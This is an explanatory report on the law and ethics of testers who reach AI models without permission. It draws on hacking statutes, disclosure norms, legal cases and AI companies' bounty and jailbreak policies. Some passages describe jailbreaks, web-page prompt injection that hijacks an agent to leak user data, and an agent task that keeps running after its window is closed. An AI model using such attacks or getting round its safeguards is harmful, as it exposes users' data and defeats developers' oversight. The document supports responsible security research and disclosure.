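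That decision did not make AI red teaming a copyright violation, and it left open whether a model's refusals count as technical protection. An older exemption for good-faith security research remains, but for programs running on someone else's computers it requires permission from the owner or operator, so it is little help to someone who lacks that permission.

Contract law gives a developer its most dependable claim. A commissioned evaluator has normally signed a document like Larkfield's letter, and using a forbidden model breaches it whether or not anything blocked access. The developer can end the work and ask a court to order the return of data. Damages may be harder to win, because the developer must show what the breach cost, and a few harmless questions may have cost almost nothing. A friend who borrows the evaluator's account has usually signed nothing with the developer, though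 the developer's public terms may apply. Companies also sometimes sue for interference with their equipment. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* lists this claim, along with contract, as filling the gap Van Buren left.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An unreleased model's hidden instructions, or details of how it works, might qualify. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a 2026 law firm alert by Bush and Gray, warns that manipulating a model into disclosing confidential information creates a risk of trade secret claims. The company must show that the person obtained the secret improperly, for example by breaking a duty of confidence, which is easier to prove against a contractor than a stranger. The claim is weaker if the company left the model open to anyone who found it, because the tester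 can argue that the company didn't take reasonable steps to protect the secret.

### Britain's stricter rule

Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do anything to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. Running a program counts as access to it, so a single question to L-5 could be enough. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the tester bypassed a barrier or learned anything. The maximum sentence is two years.

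The leading case concerned Joan Ojomo, an American Express employee in Florida whose job let her view the customer accounts assigned to her. She allegedly looked at other accounts and passed details to a man named Allison and others, who used them to take about $1 million from cash machines. The United States asked Britain to extradite Allison. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. This suggests that an AI tester's permission to use L-4 does not extend to L-5, even if both are language models on the same server and can be accessed with the same login.

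British law is less clear on whether it is unlawful to use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Two years before *Allison*, the High Court cleared two police officers who had obtained car details from the police computer for private reasons. The facts were much like Van Buren's. The Lords in *Allison* criticised the High Court's reasoning but thought its result was probably right. A tester who uses L-4 for a novel therefore has a decent defence in Britain, though a less certain one than in America.

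Good intentions do not excuse unauthorised access. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal through its website, then feared the site was a fraud and altered the web address to test it. The judge accepted that Cuthbert had meant no harm and expressed regret at convicting him, but fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. The security company NCC Group, which campaigns for a new defence, complains that the Computer Misuse Act still prohibits all unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive". Motive is indeed no defence, but the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised.

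The government has moved towards reform but has not satisfied the people who asked for it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to look at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities (Computer Weekly, 2025). In February he described an ongoing review in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The next day, opposition members of a Commons committee tried to speed this up. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a proposal that would have made ministers review the need for a defence within a year of a cybersecurity bill becoming law.

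In May 2026 the government included changes to the Act in its planned National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers* quoted campaigners who called this "a genuine turning point". Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, later said that researchers had hoped for a legal safe harbour but that the proposal was "much narrower", according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform*. No general good-faith defence appears to be in force yet, so a tester in Cuthbert's position depends on a prosecutor deciding that the case is not worth bringing.

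### The European Union's minimum

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" to all or part of an information system, at least where the person infringed a security measure and the case is not minor. Member states may set stricter rules. The directive's preamble says that a prosecution should not be based solely on a breach of terms of service or an employer's usage policy. It also says that people who did not know their access was unauthorised, or whom a company had assigned to test its security, lack criminal intent and should not be criminally liable.

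A tester who finds L-5 open, using an account that works normally but should not reach the model, has arguably not infringed a security measure. A country that has kept to the minimum offence, which requires such an infringement, might therefore acquit the tester where Britain would convict, though a country with a broader offence might not.

Some countries also protect researchers who test systems without permission. Belgium has done so since 2023. Its current law requires the researcher to act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and send a first notice to the authorities and the affected organisation within 24 hours of finding the flaw. The researcher also needs the authorities' agreement to publish. Portugal added a similar protection in December 2025. Portugal's law excludes researchers who seek payment beyond their normal earnings, bans methods such as stealing passwords,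 and requires an immediate report to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre.

These are legal defences that American and British researchers don't have, but legislators wrote them for vulnerabilities in computer systems. A researcher in Brussels who reports an open login to a restricted model fits the rule well, but one who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not.

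### One tester and two models

Suppose a contractor at Pell has permission to use L-4, and the same account also works on L-5 without another password. Larkfield's letter forbids using any other model "even if you can reach them". The table gives the likely position under each country's hacking law. It does not cover breach of contract, which the tester commits in every row.

| What the tester does | United States | United Kingdom |
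|---|---|---|
| Asks L-5 one question and reports it | Unsettled; a federal charge is very unlikely | An offence if the tester knew L-5 was off limits; a charge is unlikely |
| Keeps using L-5 | Unsettled until Larkfield objects, then probably an offence | An offence |
| Lets friends use L-5 | Probably an offence by the friends, and the tester may share the blame | An offence by the tester, and by any friend who knows |
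| Finds L-5 with leaked data | Unsettled if the leak gave only an address; an offence if it gave a password | An offence, and the leak helps prove knowledge |

Suppose a tester sends L-5 one question and then reports the access. If the tester mistook L-5 for a new version of L-4, there is no offence in either country, because American law requires intentional unauthorised access and British law requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. If the tester knew L-5 was out of scope and sent the question anyway to confirm the fault, the American answer depends on whether a letter is enough to make access unauthorised. American prosecutors would almost certainly not bring charges, since this is close to a textbook case of good-faith research. In Britain, *Allison* and Cuthbert's conviction make it an offence, though reporting it quickly is a reason for leniency. A tester who notices L-5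 in a menu and reports it without sending a prompt avoids most of the legal problem.

On the narrow reading of *Van Buren* in American law, access that was open to the tester on the first day does not become unauthorized because the tester keeps asking questions for a second week, so this is still only a breach of contract. However, the charging policy no longer protects the tester, who can no longer claim to have misunderstood. If the tester continues after Larkfield sends a written request to stop, *Power Ventures* makes liability likely in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, and courts elsewhere might follow it. British law does not require such a request, because the original letter already told the tester that L-5 was off limits.

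**Sharing.** The friends have no permission from Larkfield to use any model, so they resemble the outside hackers in Barrett's opinion more than they resemble Van Buren. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose associates used a willing employee's password after his former company had withdrawn their access. The friends' best argument is that nobody told them to stay out. That argument would be stronger if they believed the tester could invite guests. Prosecutors could charge the tester with conspiracy or with helping the friends. The CFAA's offence of trafficking in passwords does not fit a favour between friends well, because it requires an intent to defraud. Britain's Act expressly covers a person who intends to enable someone else's unauthorised access, so the tester's guilt there is fairly clear. This variant comes closest to the published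 account of the Mythos group.

**Leaked data.** Suppose a breach at another company revealed how Larkfield names its models' addresses, and the tester used the pattern to find L-5. Knowing an address does not by itself give access, and *Auernheimer* left open whether guessing one is a crime. If the leak contained a working password and the tester used it, the dispute over gates would not matter, because using a stolen password is breaking in, in the ordinary sense. In both countries the leak would be damaging evidence of what the tester knew, because people can usually find what they are meant to use without stolen documents. It would also help Larkfield bring a trade secret claim, if the naming pattern was valuable enough to qualify and had not spread so widely that it was no longer secret.

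## What should a tester do on finding unintended access?

A tester who finds unintended access should stop as soon as it is clear that the access works, tell the owner promptly and share it with nobody else. Security professionals largely agree on these rules, which they developed for websites and networks. They agree less about how far a tester may go to prove that a flaw is serious, which has led to public disputes and criminal convictions.

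### From discovery to report

An evaluator working under contract should first check the contract. Under NIST's manual on security testing, testers follow the agreed plan unless they get specific permission to depart from it, normally in writing from the person who signed the plan. If they are unsure whether something is in scope, they should discuss it with the client's contact. Suppose a tester at Pell Assessments, the invented evaluation firm, notices Larkfield's unlisted model L-5 in a menu. The tester should phone Ingrid Vale, Larkfield's head of external testing, before typing anything into the model.

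Uninvited researchers have no such contact, so they depend on any disclosure policy the owner has published. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for federal departments, requires researchers to stop and notify the owner immediately once they establish that a flaw exists or come across sensitive data. Sensitive data includes trade secrets and other proprietary information, so a single answer from an unreleased model might be enough to end a test. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, includes the same stopping point in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*.

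Researchers may use a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom gives two examples in its policy, which the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre reprinted as a model in its guideline *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Someone who can rewrite the group's homepage should add one uncontroversial word. Someone who can open a database should show the group a list of its tables, or perhaps the first record in one of them.

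Researchers should also not use one system to get into another, a technique called pivoting. CISA's template forbids pivoting and setting up a way to get back in later. Contracted testers often have more freedom. NIST expects a penetration test to cover several systems, because the client wants to know how far an attacker could get. The ban on pivoting therefore applies mainly to people whose permission does not cover the next system.

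A tester who finds unintended access should not share it with anyone else. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA published with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, lists repeated access and sharing access among the acts that a policy may prohibit. NIST recommends that each contracted tester have a separate account, which the client disables or deletes when the work ends.

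The tester should report the flaw to the owner confidentially and as soon as possible, since a criminal could find it in the meantime. Under the Dutch guideline, the person reporting may not make the report, or any further details, depend on a reward. HackerOne, a large bounty platform, also prohibits extortion in its code of conduct. The international disclosure standard, ISO/IEC 29147, is written mainly for the companies that receive reports, so it is less useful to a tester deciding when to stop.

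Last, the tester should delete what the test produced, but not too early. NIST wants testers to log every action with its time, so that the owner can tell their actions from those of a real attacker active at the same time. Bits of Freedom asks researchers to delete confidential information once Bits of Freedom has fixed the flaw. The tester should therefore keep the log and the minimum proof secure, and ask the owner when to destroy them.

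### How much proof is enough?

In October 2015 the security researcher Wes Wineberg reported a flaw that let him run commands on an Instagram server. Facebook, Instagram's owner, offered him a $2,500 bounty. Meanwhile, Wineberg had worked out some weak staff passwords, found a digital key on the server and used it to get into Instagram's online storage, where he downloaded files that included source code and more keys. He said he had avoided users' personal data. He reported the storage problem some weeks later.

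Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, phoned the head of Synack, a company Wineberg did contract work for, to complain. Wineberg took the call as a threat, though neither side sued. Stamos wrote afterwards that taking the data was unethical and had not helped Facebook understand the original flaw. Wineberg replied that the bounty's terms had not forbidden his actions and that he had exposed a much worse problem than the one Facebook had paid for.

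Wineberg was right that the second problem was worse, and Facebook might have repaired the server without noticing it. But he could have reported the key without using it, and Facebook could then have checked what the key opened. Downloading the files added little to that warning, and it meant Facebook had to trust a stranger's word about where copies of its secrets were.

Dutch courts treat any intrusion without the owner's permission as a crime unless special circumstances justify it. According to Privacy-Web, Dutch prosecutors consider whether the hacker served a substantial public interest, whether they did no more than necessary, and whether a less drastic method was available. An annex to the prosecutors' policy, Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), summarises three cases in which the defendant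 met the public-interest condition but still lost.

One defendant overheard a login and password while visiting a medical diagnostics centre. He used them at home to read patients' files. The next day he logged in again with another person, and they printed some of the records. The second person phoned the company that managed the data and, straight afterwards, a regional broadcaster. The court held that one or two files would have been enough, and that the defendant should have given the people responsible for the data a proper chance to respond. If they had not responded, going to the broadcaster might have been justified, the court said.

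Another defendant got into a web server and copied a few people's personal and payment details by hand. He then wrote a program that copied the details of 80,000 people. He reported the flaw anonymously to the media without telling the owner. According to the court, he could have stopped at the first few records and let the owner work out how many people the flaw affected.

The third defendant found that a hospital was running outdated software. He logged in on several days, gained access to data on 496,064 patients, and sent screenshots to a journalist. The court accepted his choice of a journalist because he knew from experience that the journalist would give the hospital time to protect the data before publishing. The court ruled against him because he logged in again after telling the journalist and because he had searched the records for a Dutch celebrity.

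These rulings give testers a fairly exact rule. A small sample is enough to prove that unintended access is possible, and finding out how much is exposed is the owner's job. The prosecutors admit in the same annex that hackers often have to judge these limits in a hurry and without knowing the policy, that this is hard, and that prosecutors should take it into account when deciding whether to investigate or charge someone.

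In June 2024, testers took far more than they needed to prove a flaw at Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange. The flaw let customers receive credit for deposits that were never completed. Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, said that one person had used it to credit an account with $4, which would have been enough to prove the flaw existed. Accounts linked to that person then withdrew nearly $3 million of Kraken's own money. According to Percoco, the testers refused to return it until Kraken estimated how much the flaw could have cost, which he called extortion.

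CertiK, a security company, then identified itself as the testers' employer. It said it had wanted to find out whether large withdrawals would set off Kraken's alarms, and that none had gone off over several days. It accused Kraken of threatening CertiK employees and demanding the wrong amount without saying where to send it. Kraken confirmed the next day that it had the money back, apart from a small sum lost to fees.

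CertiK's finding about the alarms was useful, but checking them was a second test, and only Kraken could decide to risk $3 million on it. With permission, CertiK could have agreed on a limit with Kraken in advance and returned each withdrawal the same day. Without an agreement, its actions were hard to distinguish from theft until it returned the money.

### A president's password

Victor Gevers, a Dutch researcher, did something that sounds worse than Wineberg's downloads, yet officials approved of his conduct. In October 2020 he said that he had logged in to Donald Trump's Twitter account by guessing the password, "maga2020!", after a handful of tries. *White House and Twitter deny hacker accessed Trump's Twitter with password 'maga2020!'* (Hackett, 2020) reported the claim alongside denials from the White House and Twitter. Some journalists also doubted it, because a screenshot that Gevers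 posted lacked an American flag that appeared in Trump's profile.

The Dutch police's high-tech crime team investigated, and prosecutors announced in December that Gevers had indeed logged in, according to DutchNews' *Dutch hacker did access Trump’s Twitter account* (2020). They decided not to charge him because he had met the criteria the courts had developed for ethical hackers, Dawn reported. Gevers told the police that he had checked the password's strength because so much was at stake if someone took over the account just before an election. He had also tried to tell the American authorities about the weakness and how to fix it, according to The Hill's *Netherlands’ public prosecutor office finds evidence of Trump Twitter hack*.

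The White House stood by its denial even then. An owner who denies that a flaw exists gives the tester a reason to go back for better evidence. The coverage does not describe Gevers doing so, and a screenshot and a truthful account to the police were enough to convince the investigators.

The decision was still generous, because Gevers had gone looking for the weakness. The NCSC's *Finding vulnerabilities in IT systems*, the Dutch government's own advice, states that nobody may search other people's systems for flaws without permission. His reputation may have helped, since he was one of the hackers whose portraits the NCSC had printed in its guideline. An unknown person who did the same might have found it harder to persuade the police. A British or American prosecutor would also have applied different law.

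### When the wrong person gives permission

In September 2019 two employees of the security firm Coalfire, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security, including that of some buildings. The two men set off an alarm, waited for the sheriff's deputies and showed them a letter of authorisation. When the sheriff arrived, he arrested them anyway, arguing that the building belonged to the county and the state had no power to let anyone break into it.

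Prosecutors charged DeMercurio and Wynn with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. State officials said they had not expected a forced entry at night, although the contract documents provided for physical tests. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Because the lawsuit was settled, no court decided whether the state could authorise the test.

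DeMercurio and Wynn followed the norms described above almost perfectly but still spent a night in jail. A precaution in NIST's manual, by then 11 years old, might have prevented this. If part of a client's network sits on someone else's equipment, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. The manual also suggests a short memorandum that testers can show to anyone who challenges them. The Coalfire testers had a letter of that kind, but from only one of the two authorities concerned.

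AI testing often involves several owners. A developer may make a model, a cloud company may host it, and a contractor may manage the evaluators' accounts. If Pell's tester asks a supervisor at Pell about L-5 and the supervisor says to try it, the tester still doesn't have valid permission, because the supervisor has no authority to give it. Under CISA's template, departments should leave a supplier's system out of scope unless the supplier has authorised testing.

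### A test with five parts

Most of what these texts and cases have in common comes down to five questions:

1. Permission: did someone entitled to allow the access allow it?
2. Necessity: did the tester have to use the access to establish the flaw, or would noticing it have been enough?
3. Proportion: how much did the tester do or take, compared with what proof required?
4. Prompt reporting: how soon did the tester tell the owner, or someone who would tell the owner?
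5. Openness: has the tester given a full and honest account, including of anything that went wrong?

The list omits the Dutch prosecutors' question about public interest because that question excludes hardly anyone. In all three convictions described above, the court agreed that the defendant had served the public interest. The list includes openness partly because, under another Dutch ruling, a court can consider a hacker's justification only if the hacker has explained what the intrusion was for.

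Permission comes first because a tester who clearly has it rarely needs the other four answers as a defence. The Gevers case shows that a lack of permission need not be decisive. The other answers matter more when a tester has less permission.

| Case | Permission | Necessity | Proportion | Prompt reporting | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineberg and Instagram | For the first flaw; disputed after that | Yes at first, then doubtful | Poor | Good at first, then slow | Good |
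| CertiK and Kraken | None for the withdrawals | $4 was enough | Very poor | After days of withdrawals | Poor until the dispute became public |
| Gevers and Trump's account | None | Arguable | Good | Good | Good |
| Coalfire in Iowa | From the state, not the county | Yes, entry was the test | Good | Waited for the deputies | Good |
| The Mythos group | None for Mythos, as far as is known | No | Poor | None to Anthropic, as far as is known | Poor |

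The last row is based on the anonymous member's account to Bloomberg. The group knew that the access worked once Mythos had responded, so it didn't need to keep using it for the next two weeks to prove that. Each request was mild, but the group shared the access and used it repeatedly, which are two of the acts that CISA's guide, published three months later, suggests prohibiting.

The Mythos group did worse on reporting and openness than any of the others. It is not known to have told Anthropic anything, and by the source's own account it tried to avoid notice. CertiK at least told Kraken about the flaw before their dispute began.

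A member of the group did eventually go to a journalist, which may count in its defence, since the court approved of the Dutch hospital hacker doing the same. But that court objected to a further login after the journalist already knew, and Bloomberg's source gave a live demonstration of Mythos. Although a careful reporter would want a demonstration, the source could have stopped on the first day, kept a screenshot and let Bloomberg ask Anthropic whether the account had reached the model.

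Reporting was easier for the contractor than for Gevers, because the contractor had an employer to call and a developer that badly wanted to know. The source's fear of reprisal is understandable, and anonymous reporting exists for people in that position. CISA gives a reporter's name to the company unless the reporter asks it not to, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. But few people held such accounts, so Anthropic might still have guessed who sent an anonymous report.

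### Reasons to go further

Some researchers think these norms protect owners too well. A company that receives a modest proof can call the flaw minor, pay a small bounty and fix only what the proof showed. Wineberg made a similar complaint. NIST's manual gives it some support. It warns that a successful attack often yields less access than a determined attacker could get, and that testers need to do more work to determine the true level of risk.

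That passage is about testers who have a contract, but other testers face the same problem. A researcher can partly solve it by explaining what the flaw would probably allow and asking the owner to check. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company whose policy the NCSC also reprints, promises to investigate any suspected weakness even without proof. A less conscientious company may ignore the report. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* recognises that reporters who get no useful reply may conclude that nobody will fix the flaw, and may publish it to force the owner to act.

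Such people can also report the flaw through a coordinator. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally makes a flaw public 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company has a fix, so the company gains little by stalling. The Dutch NCSC also acts as an intermediary and normally allows 60 days, but it cannot compel an owner to repair anything or promise that the owner won't go to court.

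A researcher can still publish everything without the owner's agreement, which the Dutch guideline calls the "big stick", and can do so without exploiting the flaw any further. Setting a publication date in advance often works better. In 2013 two young researchers used a modem they had at home from the telecoms company KPN to find that they could take over modems of that type. They planned to present the flaw at a conference in April. KPN contacted the manufacturer the same day and arranged to update its customers' modems before the end of March, according to the Openbaar Ministerie annex.

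Another objection is that owners draw the scope to exclude their worst problems. A developer might invite tests of its public chatbot but leave out the contractor accounts through which people can reach unreleased models. CISA and its partners largely agree. In their guide, they advise companies to set the widest scope possible, reasoning that arbitrary boundaries do not constrain attackers and should not constrain researchers. But in the same passage they limit researchers to the minimum testing needed to confirm a flaw, so even a very wide scope would not have covered the Mythos group's two weeks of use.

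A tester who thinks the scope is too narrow can ask for more. CISA's template invites researchers to get in touch about any excluded system they think should be tested. If the developer refuses, an uninvited researcher can usually say so publicly, and the refusal may interest customers and regulators. A confidentiality agreement may prevent a commissioned evaluator from doing the same. Evaluators therefore benefit from agreeing, before they sign, whether they may disclose what they were not allowed to test. The 2026 guide tells companies not to use confidentiality agreements to keep flaws secret.

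The fact that real attackers ignore scope doesn't justify a tester acting without permission, though it is a good reason for an owner to permit realistic tests. A locksmith needs a householder's consent to try the locks, even though burglars don't ask for it. Unannounced tests also take up security staff's time. Fox-IT explains that its staff would probably detect an uninvited scan of its network and have to investigate it, using time they could spend on actual intruders.

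The argument for going further is strongest when the flaw threatens the public, the owner has denied it, and a coordinator has failed to get the owner to act. Even then, the tester's problem is usually getting attention, and using the access further may not help. One more demonstration, carefully limited, may be defensible if someone credible asks for it and will witness it. The tester would be taking a legal risk and should be ready to explain the decision to a court.

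### When the access is to a model

A tester needs little evidence to show that they can reach a model. If L-5 appears in a menu, a screenshot may be enough, and the tester need not send any prompts. If it is unclear whether the menu entry works, the tester can ask a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. The answer will not reliably show which model wrote it, and neither would asking the model its name, since models are often wrong about that. The tester should therefore write down the account and the time so that Larkfield can look them up in its records.

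It takes slightly more to show that a model lacks its safeguards. The tester needs a request that the public version normally refuses but whose answer could hurt nobody, such as a cruel limerick about an invented person. One answer is weak evidence, because models are inconsistent. Suppose the public version agrees to such a request 5% of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance that it would agree three times in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Three answers to harmless prompts would therefore be strong evidence, and a tester who sends 300 prompts has gone beyond proving an access flaw.

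A tester needs permission to use the model to study its behavior, which can take hundreds of prompts. Whether the tester should have collected the results is a separate question from how useful they are as evidence.

"Take no more data than proof needs" also means something different with a model, because a model produces new material on request, whereas a database holds existing records. The tester should treat the model's answers as data taken from the owner, and delete any code or text it wrote once the owner no longer needs it. With an agent, the tester must also check that no task is still running, since closing the window may not stop it and the access could continue after the tester believed it had ended.

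Long waiting periods are hard to justify for this kind of flaw. The usual 45 or 60 days give a developer time to write a fix and distribute it to users, but a developer can often disable a mistakenly granted login within hours. A tester who has reported such a login and finds it still works a week later has good reason to go to a coordinator, who can shorten the timetable. The tester should not start another conversation with the model to check whether the login still works.

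Testers almost never need to use a dangerous capability to prove they have access. Larkfield already knows that L-5 can write attacks on software, or can find out more safely than the tester can. If the tester asked L-5 for a working attack, Larkfield would learn nothing about the faulty login, and the tester would have a weapon to store. If L-5 explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, the tester would still know how after deleting the file.

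The decision is harder when the tester's finding is about the capability itself. Suppose Larkfield has told the public that L-5 cannot help with a cyberattack, and a tester with accidental access suspects that this is false. Only a demonstration would directly settle whether it can. Penetration testers face a milder version of this problem, and NIST notes that they can design a test to stop just before an action that would cause damage. Similarly, someone testing a model could use a practice program built for the purpose, or ask for an early, harmless step of the task.

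Even this requires permission that the tester in the example does not have. The better course is to report the login to Larkfield and take the suspicion to a government institute that can obtain access lawfully and run the test securely. If the institute is slow or Larkfield refuses to let it in, the tester would be left without proof. That is frustrating, but the suspicion is still worth making public. An emergency might justify more, if thousands of people were about to rely on the false claim and no authority would act, but none of the cases above came close to that.

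## What do AI companies permit testers to do?

AI companies generally let uninvited researchers look for flaws in their software, and several promise not to sue people who follow the rules. They give much less permission to test how a model behaves, and their terms of use often forbid it. Commissioned evaluators can do far more, such as testing models without safeguards, but the public seldom sees the agreements they work under.

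### Public policies

Most companies treat software flaws, such as a login that opens another customer's files, differently from faults in a model's behaviour. A jailbreak, which is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse, exposes a fault in behaviour. Under the bounty terms it published in May 2026, Anthropic rewards researchers only for flaws in its "infrastructure and code". Jailbreaks, harmful answers and invented facts are out of scope, although Anthropic invites researchers to email it about safety problems.

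OpenAI has partly moved away from this division. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems specific to AI. It covers, for example, text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks are still out of scope.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now calls itself SpaceXSI. It takes reports through the bounty of the social network X, whose terms exclude model issues. The table compares these three companies' rules for uninvited researchers.

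| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the public bounty cover model behaviour? | Some risks from agents, but not jailbreaks | No | No |
| Does the company rule out legal action? | It promises a safe harbour, including for research on models | Yes, for good-faith security research within its rules | No promise in the bounty terms |
| Does it rule out account bans? | No explicit promise | No | No, and it can suspend users without notice |
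| Who decides what good faith is? | The rules define it | Anthropic, at its "sole discretion" | The bounty terms have no definition |
| What are the rules on unreleased models? | None by name; report access beyond your permissions as a security flaw | None by name; use a flaw only as far as proof requires | None by name in the bounty terms |
| May researchers publish? | With permission, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days | After Anthropic confirms in writing | After the company closes the report |

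The entries on OpenAI's safe harbour and publication rules reflect the terms that OpenAI had in July 2024.

Google, Meta and Microsoft also concentrate on security. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists several kinds of attack on models that Google accepts reports of, such as extracting training data or stealing the model, but Google excludes jailbreaks. Meta's bounties cover only privacy and security issues. Microsoft offers a legal safe harbour to people who follow its bounty rules. Its bounty for the Copilot assistant excludes prompt tricks that affect only the person using them.

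Researchers who study a model's behaviour also have to consider the terms of use, which may prohibit testing that another part of the company welcomes. SpaceXSI's August *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Only members of an official red team, or people with the company's written consent, may bypass its safeguards. But in February 2026, when the company was called xAI, its security page gave an address for reporting jailbreaks to its safety team. Under the August policy, anyone else who finds a jailbreak and reports it there admits to a breach. The company may welcome the report, but its *Terms of Service* (2026) also allow it to close the researcher's account without notice, leaving only an appeal by email.

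Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid attempts to bypass the features that block harmful content, and its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* treats such attempts as a sign of misuse. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. These exceptions are at Google's discretion, so a researcher can't be sure of one before starting.

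**Unreleased models.** A researcher who stumbles on an unreleased model has found a software flaw, so the report falls into the better-protected category. OpenAI directs reports of access "beyond authorized permissions" to its security bounty. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers misconfigurations, but researchers may not exploit one more than they must to prove it exists, or use data they reach through it. Neither company permits researchers to study the model they have found, so those who did would probably lose the safe harbour.

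Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But its bounty terms forbid researchers to disclose a flaw "to a third party or to the public" until Anthropic confirms in writing, and they set no deadline for that confirmation. Read literally, the terms would also stop a researcher from taking an ignored report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. OpenAI's 90-day target is better because a researcher can at least point it out if the company misses it.

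### Private bounties

Companies pay outsiders to attack their models' safeguards, usually in private programmes. Applicants accepted into Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current filters. They look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of questions, and test it on harmful biological questions that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI runs a comparable programme and has raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

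Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without express permission, they may not disclose the jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has fixed them, or describe the models and safeguards they tested. Keeping a working biological jailbreak secret is sensible, but secrecy is harder to defend after the fix, because it then mainly prevents other researchers from checking how serious the problem was and whether the fix worked.

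These programmes can also give individuals lawful access to systems the public can't use, although the company chooses who gets in and what they test. In 2025 Anthropic invited researchers from an earlier bounty to attack a safety system it had not yet released, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

### The case for a safe harbour

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and 22 colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies were deterring useful research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator produced close copies of existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning, which cost him hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

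The paper's evidence for a wider chilling effect is thinner, because it comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues. The co-authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who never began such research. This could make the problem look smaller than it is, because the people most deterred would be missing. But the sample could also make the problem look larger, because researchers who had lost accounts had more reason to join the paper than those who had never had trouble.

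Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour. A company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would also treat their work as authorised under hacking law and waive any terms of use that prohibit it. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

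The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. Most academics are unlikely to be sued, but an automated filter can ban them in the middle of a project, and they may need the same account for other work. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, provide a real appeal, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might be against its interests.

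This promise is harder to keep, because a company has to distinguish researchers from attackers who send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Alternatively, the company could investigate after a suspension, ideally with independent reviewers. Approval in advance is more useful to a researcher with a deadline, but it favours well-connected people, and a company could choose partners that rarely criticise it.

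Researchers would still have to stay within the listed systems, so neither promise would excuse testing beyond scope. The proposal would widen the scope to include any bad behaviour by a public model, but it would not permit testing of unreleased models, even by someone who could reach them.

#### Who judges good faith?

Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that a company must not judge good faith "at the sole discretion" of its own staff. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that right in 2024. Research into a company's product can embarrass it or help people who are suing it, so the company has a motive to decide that an unwelcome researcher acted in bad faith. It could then withdraw the safe harbour when the researcher most needs it. Their proposal would instead let researchers justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

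Anthropic kept the phrase "final and sole discretion" in its May 2026 terms but softened it by promising to "generally presume" good faith in anyone who follows a list of rules, most of which are specific enough for an outsider to check. Only the company can make the quick first decision needed when an attack is under way, but that doesn't explain why its decision must be final. Anthropic could keep the power to block an account immediately and let an outside reviewer decide later whether the researcher had kept to the rules.

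#### What companies have adopted

OpenAI was the first to respond to the 2024 proposal. After reading a draft, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In June 2024, three of them presented the proposal to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

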